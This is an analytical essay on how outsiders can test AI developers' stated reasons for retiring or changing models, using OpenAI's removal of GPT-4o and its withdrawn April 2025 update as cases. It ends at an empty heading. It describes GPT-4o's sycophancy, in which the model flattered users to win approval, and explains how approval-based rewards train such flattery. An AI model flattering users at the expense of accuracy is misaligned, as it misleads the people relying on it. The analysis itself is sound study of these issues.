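# Are AI developers' stated reasons for retiring, retraining and restricting models accurate?

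## What makes a stated reason accurate, and how outsiders can test it

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI withdraw old models, change the behaviour of current ones and limit who may use others. They usually tell the public why, for example that few people used the model, that it cost too much to run, that they needed the computers for a newer one, that it was dangerous, or that a government ordered the change. A stated reason is what a developer publicly says caused such a decision. Customers plan around these statements, and anyone judging how a developer weighs safety against money has to rely on them to some degree.

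If a company says it withdrew a model because few people used it, the obvious check is the usage figure. A low figure would confirm that few people used the model, but not that this was why the company withdrew it. The company may have kept other models with even fewer users. It may have known the figure for months and done nothing until it was sued. Or usage may have fallen because the company had already moved the model to the bottom of a menu.

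### The decisions and the people who make them

A language model consists of weights, learned numbers that a company can store like any other file. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, and it ties up expensive processors for as long as the company offers the model. People reach a model through a chat product such as ChatGPT or through an API, which lets other companies' software call the model. A snapshot is one fixed, dated version of a model. For example, OpenAI's list of coming shutdowns includes two snapshots of GPT-4o, from August and November 2024.

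A company deprecates a model when it announces that it will withdraw the model on a later date, and retires the model when it ends access. Anthropic told developers on 23 November 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027, according to its *Model deprecations* page. Sixty days is the shortest notice Anthropic allows itself for a public model. It has committed to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly, including retired ones, for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could offer them again. OpenAI tells some developers that they may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity.

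Retraining changes a model's behaviour through further training, which alters its weights. A developer might retrain a model to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Developers can also edit the written instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins. This is quicker and leaves the weights unchanged, so a company that calls such an edit "retraining" is describing it inaccurately. If a developer changes how a deployed system behaves without publicly disclosing it, which is called a silent update, outsiders have no stated reason to test.

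A restriction limits who may use a model, or what they may use it for, while the model continues to exist. Developers often defend restrictions by citing documents they have published, such as system cards, which describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and safety frameworks, which set out which measured capabilities trigger which precautions.

An outsider testing a stated reason first needs to know who made the decision, because it is not always the developer. Anthropic sets retirement dates for the platforms it operates, but Amazon and Google set their own for the Claude models they sell through Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service on Google Cloud. The same model can therefore retire on different dates for different companies' reasons. Governments can also order restrictions.

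### Three conditions of accuracy

A stated reason is accurate when it meets three conditions. The fact the developer cites is true. That fact helped cause the decision, so without it the decision would have been different, later or less likely. And the developer has not left out a larger cause, meaning one whose absence would have changed the decision more.

The first two conditions are close to those social scientists test in process tracing, a method for finding causes within a single case. James Mahoney, in an article in *Sociological Methods and Research*, describes tests that help establish that an event took place, that an outcome followed, and that the event caused the outcome. The third condition is needed because developers are explaining their decisions to customers. A historian can name one of several causes without misleading anybody, but a customer who hears "we withdrew it because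 few people used it" will take low usage to be the main cause.

A stated reason can be inaccurate in several ways, and the differences affect what can fairly be said about the speaker. For example, a developer might say it retired a model because few people used it. That reason is false if many people used the model, and partial if low usage mattered but a lawsuit mattered more. A pretext is a reason the speaker gives in place of the one they know led to the decision. It can cite a true fact, so proving a pretext takes evidence of what the speaker knew (courts have their own tests for this). A speaker can also be sincerely wrong about why they made a decision.

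Some stated reasons are too vague to test. OpenAI told developers in an email, which a user posted on its forum as *Deprecation notice*, that it would deprecate a set of older models "to improve reliability and simplify model selection". Removing any model would simplify selection, so simplification cannot explain why OpenAI chose these ones.

### Reasons that justify and reasons that motivate

Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which are the reasons for which somebody acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for a finance minister to introduce it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Her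 press release could still truthfully say that the tax will reduce obesity, even though that was not why she introduced it.

Companies tend to phrase their explanations as justifications. Low usage is a sensible reason to retire a model, but that is not evidence that a company acted on it. In the encyclopedia's example, someone has two reasons to vacuum early in the morning, that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but acts on only one of them. Such cases are central to the philosopher Donald Davidson's 1963 argument that the reasons people act on cause their actions. If he was right, the reason the person acted on differs from the other because it caused the action, and outsiders can look for evidence of causes in dates, comparisons and changes of course without access to anyone's private thoughts.

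False beliefs complicate this a little. Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity is his motive, but his belief in it explains the killing. Executives who retire a popular model for low usage because they misread a chart make the same kind of error. Their stated reason fails the first condition, even though they report their thinking honestly.

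People sometimes misreport their own motives without meaning to. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes and sometimes do not know that a stimulus has affected them. In their best-known example, shoppers comparing identical stockings favoured the pair on the right but gave reasons other than its position. For decades, many psychologists thought the lesson applied generally.

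Newer work suggests that people know their own decision processes better than older research implied. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make a hundred choices between homes or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then report how much weight they had given to each attribute. On average, these reports correlated with the weights that computational models estimated from the choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. Observers who saw all the choices and were paid for accuracy estimated the weights less accurately than the people who had made the choices. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects to the older scepticism on conceptual grounds, arguing that sceptics fault introspection for missing the psychological causes of the decision process when what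 it should reveal is the process itself.

That objection is less reassuring about drivers, because a driver is a cause. The experiments also involved individuals reporting their own recent choices with nothing to hide, while a press officer explaining a committee's decision is in a position more like that of the observers. So a developer could still be sincerely wrong about its reasons, though we shouldn't assume this just because it is the most polite explanation.

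### Whether a company has a motive at all

Several executives may approve retiring a model for different reasons, one to free processors, another to end a legal risk, and a third because the other two wanted it. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued that Congress is "a 'they,' not an 'it'" and so has no single intention. Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, agrees about Congress but thinks a corporation can have a single intention because its members delegate. If they have delegated legal strategy to the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, her intention to settle a lawsuit counts as the company's, even if most staff have never heard of the case.

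On this view, the company's reason for a retirement depends on who had authority over it. If one person did, her reason is the company's reason. If a group decided without agreeing on a rationale, there may be no "real motive" to find. The group's decision still had drivers, which is why the definition of a driver refers to causes and makes no claim about a corporate mind.

A public explanation also has some weight regardless of anyone's motives. The law professor Bell argues that legislatures have an obligation to explain their statutes, and that courts should recognise those explanations because the legislature proclaimed them publicly, whatever its members privately wanted. Part of this argument also applies to companies. A developer that tells the public a model was too dangerous has named a standard that others can apply to its next model.

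### Six tests

Outsiders can put six questions to a stated reason. The examples are invented.

1. Timing: did the cited fact exist, and did the company know it, before it decided? If usage fell only after the company took a model off its main menu, low usage cannot explain the removal from the menu.
2. Like cases: does the reason apply equally to models that the company left alone? A company that retires a model with 2 percent of requests and keeps one with 1 percent needs some further reason.
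3. Internal records against public words: do memos and minutes from the time give the same reason? A planning memo that discusses a lawsuit for four pages and never mentions usage counts heavily against "few people used it".
4. The number: does it measure what the company claims? "One percent of users chose it" means one in five of those who could, if only one user in twenty had the option.
5. Later conduct: once the reason lapses, does the decision lapse with it? A company that withdrew a model for want of processors, and then doubles its processors, should bring the model back or explain why not.
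6. The counterfactual: would the company have decided the same way without the cited fact? If it retires every model at eighteen months, it would have retired this one at any level of use.

The tests differ in strength. Process tracers distinguish a hoop test, which a hypothesis must pass to survive, from a smoking-gun test, which is enough to sustain a hypothesis but, as *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* (2014) explains, does not exclude other explanations. Timing is a hoop test because it rules out any reason that arose after the decision but does not confirm one that arose before it. A candid memo can be smoking-gun evidence. Comparisons of similar cases fall somewhere between, since two models seldom match in everything except the factor at issue, and a company may have a reasonable explanation for keeping one of them. Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly, but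 the other five tests, a company's written rules and its past decisions all supply evidence about it.

Outsiders can apply the timing test by comparing the notice a developer promises with the notice it gives. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", but lists three months for GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. The gap proves nothing by itself, since OpenAI may class the model differently or have made an exception for a mundane reason, but outsiders can ask the company to explain it.

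Critics' explanations need testing as much as companies' do. *Process tracing briefing*, from TASO, a British research centre on higher education, warns that the more someone modifies a hypothesis to fit contrary evidence, the more important it becomes to test new implications. A critic who attributes a model's retirement to a lawsuit, then to cost, then to embarrassment, without testing any of these explanations, is no more credible than a company that keeps changing its own.

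### When two reasons would each have been enough

Suppose a developer, Tarn, has two written rules. It retires any model whose share of requests stays below 2 percent for three months, and gives ninety days' notice. Its safety framework also requires it to withdraw a model within two weeks if the model fails a test for dangerous medical advice. In June, Tarn's oldest model has had 1.4 percent of requests for three months, and it fails the medical test. Managers cite both rules when they meet to discuss the model. Tarn withdraws it ten days later and says that few people used it.

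The cited fact is true, and whether it was also a driver can be tested by setting the other factor aside and asking whether this one then decides the matter. This step is needed because the withdrawal was overdetermined, meaning it had two or more drivers, each sufficient alone. Tarn would have withdrawn the model over the failed test even if usage had been high, and over low usage even if the model had passed. Changing only one factor therefore makes it seem, absurdly, that neither mattered and the withdrawal had no cause. But without the failed test, the decision would have depended on usage, and with high usage, it would have depended on the test result. Both factors were drivers, given that the managers acted on both. Like the spare reason for vacuuming, a rule that nobody at the meeting had in mind would have played no part in the decision.

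Customers had ten days' notice, but they would have had ninety if low usage had been the only reason. The failed test explains both the retirement and the short notice, so it was the larger driver. Tarn left it out, which makes the stated reason partial. If the safety rule had set no deadline and Tarn had given the usual ninety days, neither driver would have been larger. The same sentence about low usage would then have met all three conditions, even though people who took dangerous medical advice from the model would still not know that it was dangerous. Accuracy in this sense is a modest standard that a company can meet without being candid.

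### How much the statement itself proves

A company with two possible motives will often prefer to voice the one that costs it less. Low usage embarrasses nobody, whereas an admission of harm can bring lawsuits and bad press. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what this preference does to the value of the statement:

odds after the statement = odds before it × (probability of the statement if usage was the driver ÷ probability of the statement if harm was the driver)

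The second factor on the right is the likelihood ratio. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that usage and harm are equally likely to have driven the decision before the company gives a reason. Suppose also that the company would say "low usage" with probability 0.9 if usage was the driver, and with probability 0.6 if harm was. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so the statement moves the odds from 1:1 to 1.5:1 and raises the probability that usage was the driver only from 50 to 60 percent.

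A single comparison with other models can outweigh the company's statement. Suppose the company kept three models with fewer users, which it would do with probability 0.2 if low usage was the real reason and 0.6 if harm was. The odds that usage was the real reason then fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × (0.2 ÷ 0.6) = 0.5, a probability of about 33 percent. Penalties for false statements can make the statement stronger evidence. If fear of exposure cut the chance that the company would falsely cite low usage from 0.6 to 0.1, the same statement would raise the probability that usage was the real reason from 50 to 90 percent.

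The Tarn example shows that usage and harm can both drive a decision, but the calculation treats them as mutually exclusive. It needs "both" as a third hypothesis. If the three hypotheses start out equally likely, and a company with both drivers has a 0.8 chance of mentioning only usage, the statement raises the probability that usage was at least one driver from 67 to 74 percent.

By the same reasoning, a company's gain and its denials are both weak evidence of its motives. Almost any retirement benefits the company, if only by lowering running costs, so a gain is nearly as likely under one explanation as under another. Honest and dishonest companies would both issue a denial. Admissions that damage the company deserve more weight, but only if the damage is real. A developer that calls its model too dangerous to release, for example, may also be advertising how powerful it is.

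Nobody can measure these probabilities for a real company. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* says that in qualitative research they "cannot be unambiguously specified", but recommends the exercise partly because it shows exactly where people disagree. Someone who trusts the company more than the example's numbers imply can say which number they think is wrong, usually the 0.6.

### Four verdicts

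A stated reason is supported when evidence beyond the developer's own statement suggests that it meets all three conditions. It is partial when the cited fact was true and helped drive the decision, but the evidence points to a larger driver that the developer left out. It is contradicted when the evidence shows that the cited fact was false or did not drive the decision. A contradicted reason is not necessarily a pretext, because the speaker may have been mistaken. A reason is untestable when outsiders cannot tell whether it meets the conditions, because it is too vague or the records needed to check it are private.

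Whether a stated reason is contradicted or untestable often depends on what the absence of evidence shows. TASO borrows an example from the political scientists Bennett and Checkel, in which a person who feels in a pocket for change and finds none has strong evidence that there is none, because a coin would have been hard to miss. Similarly, a court that has obtained every document about a decision and finds no mention of usage has good evidence that usage was not the reason. An outsider who finds no mention of it in the few documents that a company chose to publish has learned almost nothing.

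## Why OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4o in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, the longest run of any model excluding the one ChatGPT launched with, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Many users found it warm and grew attached to it. It was also sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew one update in April 2025 for that reason. People have since sued the company, alleging that conversations with ChatGPT led to suicides and delusions. OpenAI tried twice to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT and succeeded in February 2026, when it told users that hardly anyone still chose the model.

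### Two attempts

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o the same day. At the launch demonstration, OpenAI staff asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers could have the model back. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, a Fortune article (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), reports that he also said OpenAI would look at how many people used GPT-4o when deciding when to retire it. He said this more than five months before OpenAI cited a usage figure.

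By late October, Altman was also citing harm to users. In a livestreamed session dominated by questions about GPT-4o, he said that some people loved the model but that it "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want". He promised that paying adults would keep access, at least for now. *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved* (Schechner, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article that the Indian newspaper Mint also carried, reports these remarks. Some later accounts omit the "for now" in the Journal's report, making the retirement look like a broken promise.

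OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4o on 29 January 2026 and removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for a particular task.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI (2026) gave three reasons in the announcement. The first was that "these improvements are now in place", meaning changes to the personality of newer models, better support for creative work and more ways to customise ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI said it had made these changes in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after hearing from people who missed GPT-4o. The second was that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2, with "only 0.1% of users" still choosing GPT-4o on a given day. The third was that retiring models "allows us to focus on improving the models most people use today".

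OpenAI mentioned neither harm nor lawsuits. It had been more forthcoming the previous August, when, as Wu notes, it listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. In January it listed improvements in warmth, creativity and choice, but no longer mentioned emotional reliance.

OpenAI wrote that it was announcing the retirement "today because" of the improvements and the low usage. Read literally, these first two reasons explain why OpenAI acted in January, but not why it wanted to retire GPT-4o, which it had wanted to do since at least August. In the same post, OpenAI described the months in between as time that some users had needed to move their work to other models, which suggests that it never meant the reprieve to be permanent.

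### What officials reportedly said in private

A few days before the shutdown, the Journal published a different account. According to Schechner's sources, who had been briefed on the decision, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were scrapping GPT-4o "in part" because the company found its potential for harmful outcomes difficult to contain, and they preferred to push users towards safer models.

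This account bears directly on whether OpenAI gave the same reason internally as it did publicly, but it is much weaker evidence than an internal memo would be. The sources are anonymous, they were "briefed on" the decision and may not have taken part in it, and Schechner cites no document. The sources also did not say how large a part harm played. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, a technology news site's summary of the Journal's article, says harm played "a central role", which is more than the Journal reported.

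An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the cases in the lawsuits were heartbreaking and that the company was still training ChatGPT to recognise distress. The article contains no answer from OpenAI on whether harm was a reason for the retirement. When Fortune asked for comment, a spokesperson pointed to the January announcement. A company being sued would probably respond this way whether or not the Journal's sources were right, so these responses don't settle the matter.

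Still, there are reasons to take the report seriously. It is awkward for a company to admit that it struggled to contain a product's harms while people are suing over them, and the admission fits what Altman had already said in public. Wu also records a November 2025 post by a member of OpenAI's technical staff, which he later deleted, calling GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", meaning that it did not behave as its developers should want, and hoping it would die soon. At least one employee therefore wanted the model gone for reasons unrelated to usage, though nothing suggests that the decision was his.

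The Journal's sources also said that staff had workshopped how to announce the retirement in a way that respected users. This is poor evidence that the stated reasons were a pretext, because a company withdrawing a product its customers are fond of would choose its words carefully even if its reasons were true.

### The lawsuits

When OpenAI made its announcement, it faced thirteen lawsuits in California alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' suicides, suicide attempts and mental breakdowns and, in at least one case, to a user killing another person. A judge agreed to let the cases proceed together, but that decision does not bear on whether the allegations are true.

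The Tech Justice Law Project, a legal organisation that brought more than half of the cases, thinks OpenAI retired the model because of the lawsuits. In the *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026), the group's director, Meetali Jain, said it was "no coincidence" that OpenAI announced the retirement one day before the judge's ruling. She said the company seemed to care more about avoiding liability before a likely stock market flotation than about its users, and alleged that it had known from the beginning that the model was particularly dangerous.

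The timing is weaker evidence than Jain suggests. The ruling could not have caused the announcement, which came first, although OpenAI's lawyers presumably knew that a ruling was coming. (The Journal's article implies that the judge ruled in the first week of February, which would put the two events further apart.) OpenAI's existing schedule could also explain the dates. It had already announced that it would retire two versions of GPT-5 on 13 February. If it wanted to retire GPT-4o on the same day and give users about two weeks' notice, it had to announce this at the end of January.

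Other lawyers suing OpenAI also make the broader claim that legal risk pushed the company to act. This is plausible, but hard to separate from the Journal's account. Withdrawing a model does nothing about existing legal claims, but it prevents new ones by stopping conversations that might do harm. An executive worried about either users or lawsuits would therefore have asked for the model to be withdrawn.

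In October 2026 the same organisation, now called Tech Justice Law, filed three more suits in San Francisco, one of them over the death of a fifteen-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately in the same week. The families were still fighting their cases on 1 December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, and it was still unclear whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The October suits can't have influenced a decision made in January. They matter here mainly because a court could make OpenAI hand over documents that show what its executives were thinking.

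### What the 0.1 percent measures

OpenAI didn't say how many people the 0.1 percent stood for, so reporters worked it out for themselves and got very different answers. Quiroz-Gutierrez took an estimate of 100 million daily users and arrived at about 100,000 people. TechCrunch took 800 million weekly users and arrived at about 800,000, a sum that Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων*, a Greek report of its article, repeats:

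800,000,000 × 0.001 = 800,000

The 800,000 estimate multiplies a daily share by a weekly total. It is correct if OpenAI calculated the share by dividing the number of people who chose GPT-4o on a given day by the number of weekly users. If OpenAI instead divided by the number of people who used ChatGPT that day, the estimate is too high, because fewer people use ChatGPT on a given day than over a week. OpenAI's wording allows either calculation, and the company has not disclosed which it used.

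A bigger problem is that most of the people in the denominator could not have chosen GPT-4o. Only those paying at least $20 a month had access, and they had to pick the model from a submenu for every new chat. The share among people who could choose it is therefore:

share among those with access = 0.1% ÷ fraction of users with access

OpenAI did not publish that fraction in the announcement either, so the fractions in this table are purely illustrative.

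| Assumed fraction of users with access | Share of them choosing GPT-4o each day |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 0.5% |

The fraction has to come from the same group of users that OpenAI counted. Subscribers probably open ChatGPT more often than other users, so they would make up a larger share of daily users than of weekly users, and the correction would be smaller if OpenAI counted daily users.

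Even in the top row of the table, nineteen out of twenty people with access to GPT-4o chose something else on a typical day, so it was not popular. But "only 0.1%" makes it sound as if nearly all ChatGPT users had decided against GPT-4o, when most of them could not use it.

Usage was also low partly because OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as the default, limited it to subscribers and put it in a submenu. From September 2025, OpenAI also switched some emotional conversations to other models partway through, whichever model the user had picked. Low usage can't be why OpenAI tried to remove GPT-4o on 7 August, because it had been the default model until that day.

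However, low usage was probably one reason OpenAI went through with removing GPT-4o on its second attempt. In August OpenAI backed down because too many customers objected. By January far fewer people were using the model, so OpenAI risked less by removing it. OpenAI probably would not have retired it on fifteen days' notice if a tenth of ChatGPT's users had still been using it.

### The models that left and the copies that stayed

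OpenAI retired GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and the two GPT-5 versions on the same day as GPT-4o. It retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, according to its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The Journal's sources and the Tech Justice Law Project both singled out GPT-4o as the dangerous one. If danger had been OpenAI's only concern, it would have had no need to retire the other five models that day. Retiring them together looks much more like clearing old models out of a menu, which is what OpenAI said it was doing.

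This is decent evidence that OpenAI wanted to simplify its range of models, but weaker evidence that it had no other reason to remove GPT-4o. A company with a private reason to drop one model could retire it along with others. OpenAI published no usage figures for the other models, so nobody outside the company can check whether GPT-4o had fewer users than, say, o4-mini.

The retirement of GPT-5.1 is slightly at odds with OpenAI's first reason. In January, OpenAI had named GPT-5.1 as one of the two models in which it had addressed the complaints of GPT-4o's users. OpenAI may well have carried those improvements into later models, but anyone who moved to GPT-5.1 on 13 February had to move again 26 days later, including people who disliked adjusting to a new model.

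OpenAI made no changes to the API when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, but four days later it removed "chatgpt-4o-latest", the API version that matched the GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It kept older snapshots. Wu found that the newest of these, from November 2024, was still available on 16 August 2026, six months after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. Wu also found that OpenAI had never released a snapshot of the later version that ChatGPT users knew. The November snapshot is now on OpenAI's list of coming shutdowns.

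OpenAI removed the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o and the API version closest to it, and left older snapshots in the API. A company worried about safety would start with those two versions, because the alleged harms came from long, intimate conversations in a consumer product. But people can have such conversations through the API too, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users were already rebuilding GPT-4o that way. The API notice periods in OpenAI's *Deprecations* have a safety exception, and the company could have used it if it had thought the older snapshots dangerous.

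A company worried mainly about lawsuits would probably have done much the same, removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT but keeping it in the API. The people suing had used ChatGPT, whereas API customers are mostly businesses building their own products, and OpenAI could at least try to shift some of the blame to them in a lawsuit. Cost would also explain the decision. Subscribers pay the same monthly fee however much they use an old model, while API customers pay for each request, so OpenAI had more reason to keep the model running for API customers. Shutting the model down entirely would have saved more money but lost the API revenue.

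The API evidence therefore does little to distinguish the three motives. The extra time for business and education customers is slightly more informative. OpenAI let them keep GPT-4o in Custom GPTs for seven weeks after everyone else had lost it, even though education customers include universities, which have many young users. It is hard to see why OpenAI would do this if it thought the model was urgently dangerous. The delay makes sense if OpenAI thought GPT-4o was somewhat worse than its replacements and was in no great hurry to remove it.

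### Whether the replacements were better

OpenAI's first reason depends on whether newer models gave GPT-4o's users what they had valued in it. Many protesters complained that the newer models lacked GPT-4o's empathy, and Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested that claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They wrote fourteen conversations in which a user brings a problem such as grief, panic attacks or thoughts of suicide to an AI system. They ran each conversation five times with each of three models, GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and had an automated system score all 2,100 responses from 1 to 10.

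The average empathy scores were 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, and the differences were not statistically significant. The models did differ on safety. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis, scoring 9.20 against GPT-4o's 8.41. Early in a conversation with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored only 3.6, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. However, GPT-5-mini was more willing to give advice better left to professionals, and scored 9.28 for the safety of its advice against GPT-4o's 9.70. When Keeman and Keeman combined all their measures into one score, the three models again did not differ significantly.

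This gives OpenAI only limited support, because the experiment used GPT-5-mini rather than GPT-5.2, the model that OpenAI said most people had moved to. The user's messages were also scripted in advance, so the experiment could not capture the effect of months of familiarity with one model, and another language model did the scoring. The crisis results do make the Journal's account more plausible, because OpenAI's staff could have noticed the same weakness and worried about it, but they don't show that the staff acted on that worry.

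The protests were also about more than empathy. Lai (2026) studied the reaction to the first removal in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, using 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers coded every post. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Many users complained about having no say. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Among the 31 posts with the strongest language about being forced to switch, 52 percent also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15 percent of posts with little or no language about losing a choice. Lai treats this result as suggestive because it rests on so few posts.

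Wu's study is much larger and covers both removals, with 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the retired model, classified the 57,419 posts that were clear enough. About 40 percent of the classified posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and 28 percent of those said that nothing else was an adequate substitute, which contradicts OpenAI's first reason fairly directly. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46 percent asked OpenAI to disclose and explain its changes, answer users' concerns or take responsibility for its decisions, slightly more than the 42 percent that asked for access to GPT-4o itself.

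Neither study measures the views of GPT-4o's users as a whole, because both sampled only people who used a protest hashtag. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. Wu has checked the classification of users' reasons on a sample of 200 posts but has not yet done the same for their demands, so the 46 percent could change. Lai's data stop months before OpenAI cited the 0.1 percent figure, and none of Wu's categories isolates posts about it. The studies do show that a vocal group of users rejected the claim that the replacements were good enough, but not how many quieter users were content with GPT-5.2.

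### Verdicts

Outsiders cannot test whether OpenAI retired GPT-4o because improvements were in place, as it claimed. The new settings exist, and anyone can try them. But people dispute whether the settings satisfied those who preferred GPT-4o, and OpenAI has published nothing that shows how the model's former users responded to its successors. OpenAI had also tried to retire GPT-4o in August, before it made any of these improvements. The improvements may have made the company more comfortable about trying again, but only internal records could show that.

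The low-usage reason is also untestable, though it comes closer to meeting the conditions for accuracy. Nobody has produced evidence that the 0.1 percent figure is false, although it is misleading about the model's popularity among people who could choose it. Low usage probably helped cause the decision, since Altman had named it as the criterion in advance and strong demand had reversed the first attempt. It is unclear whether the reason meets the third condition, that OpenAI left out no larger cause. If the Journal's sources are right, OpenAI left out harm as a cause, but "in part" could mean a small part or most of it. The stated reason would be partial if documents showed that harm mattered more than usage, and supported if they showed that harm barely came up.

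OpenAI said it wanted to focus on widely used models, and the evidence supports this for the batch as a whole. OpenAI retired six models in one day and GPT-5.1 a month later, as a company trying to maintain fewer models would, and nothing suggests a larger hidden reason for dropping GPT-4.1 or o4-mini. For GPT-4o, the same doubt remains about whether harm was a reason, so the stated reason can't be tested.

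There is no good evidence that any of the three stated reasons was a pretext. But OpenAI could have believed everything it wrote in January and still left out something that its users and the people suing it would have wanted to know.

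## Why OpenAI withdrew a flattering update in April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, nine months before announcing the model's retirement. The company began rolling out the update to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025, finished the next day and started removing it on Monday 28 April. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them to an absurd degree. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential".

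OpenAI's reasons for releasing this update are separate from its reasons for withdrawing it, but the two are easily confused. Most of what OpenAI has published explains how the model came to flatter people, which by itself doesn't explain either decision.

### Two accounts, three days apart

OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company wrote that it had wanted to make the model's default personality more intuitive, but had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and overlooked how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It mentioned users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only as something it generally used in training. It did not say whether anyone had tested the update or had doubts about it. The software developer Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called the post "relatively thin" and thought it more notable that OpenAI had addressed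 the problem on its news site at all.

The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and was much fuller. It said that the update had introduced an additional training signal based on the thumbs ratings. The update had generally done well in automated tests and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried it with those of other users. But some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no pre-launch test for it, so it had to choose between good results and a few people's impressions. It launched the update because of the "positive signals" from users, and now admitted that "this was the wrong call".

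The May account could also explain why the model suddenly became worse in late April, because it described a new training signal. The April account could not, if OpenAI had always trained on thumbs ratings in the same way. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose reaction appears in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took the May account to mean that OpenAI had never before used the ratings as an additional reward, and he thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, but the company hasn't explained how.

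### How rewarding approval produces flattery

In its May account, OpenAI said it starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system scores them using several reward signals, and OpenAI updates the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely.

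Suppose one of those signals reflects whether users would give a response a thumbs-up. Someone asks about a business plan with a serious flaw, and the model can either point out the flaw or flatter the user by calling the plan brilliant. The user rates the reply months before finding out whether the business works. Some users will appreciate the warning, but if flattering replies get more approval on average, they earn higher scores and training makes them more likely. After many rounds, the model flatters people by default, even if nobody at the company wanted it to. The score records that users approved, but not whether they approved because the reply was right or because it was pleasant to read. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting "quirks in the human evaluators" to look preferable without becoming better.

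Approval is only one signal among several, and the balance between them matters:

total reward = (weight₁ × main signal) + (weight₂ × user approval) + …

OpenAI said that its main signal had been holding sycophancy in check until the new changes weakened its influence, and that each change had looked beneficial individually. Some invented numbers show how both could be true. Suppose that, after weighting, the main signal favours the honest reply by 4 points, and a new signal favours the flattering reply by 3. The honest reply still wins by 1. A second change that also favours flattery by 3 would be just as harmless alone, so engineers who tested the changes separately would have approved both. With both changes in the same model, the flattering reply wins by 2.

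OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It has not published the model's weights or the results of retraining it with one change removed at a time, so outsiders cannot check how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

The A/B test had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI measures such tests by thumbs ratings, which of two responses users prefer and how much people use the model. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on these measures whether or not it has become more useful, so the good result was very weak evidence that the update had made the model more useful. The expert testers were a more independent check because they judged the conversations against what OpenAI wanted from the model, not by whether people had enjoyed them.

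### What the New York Times reported

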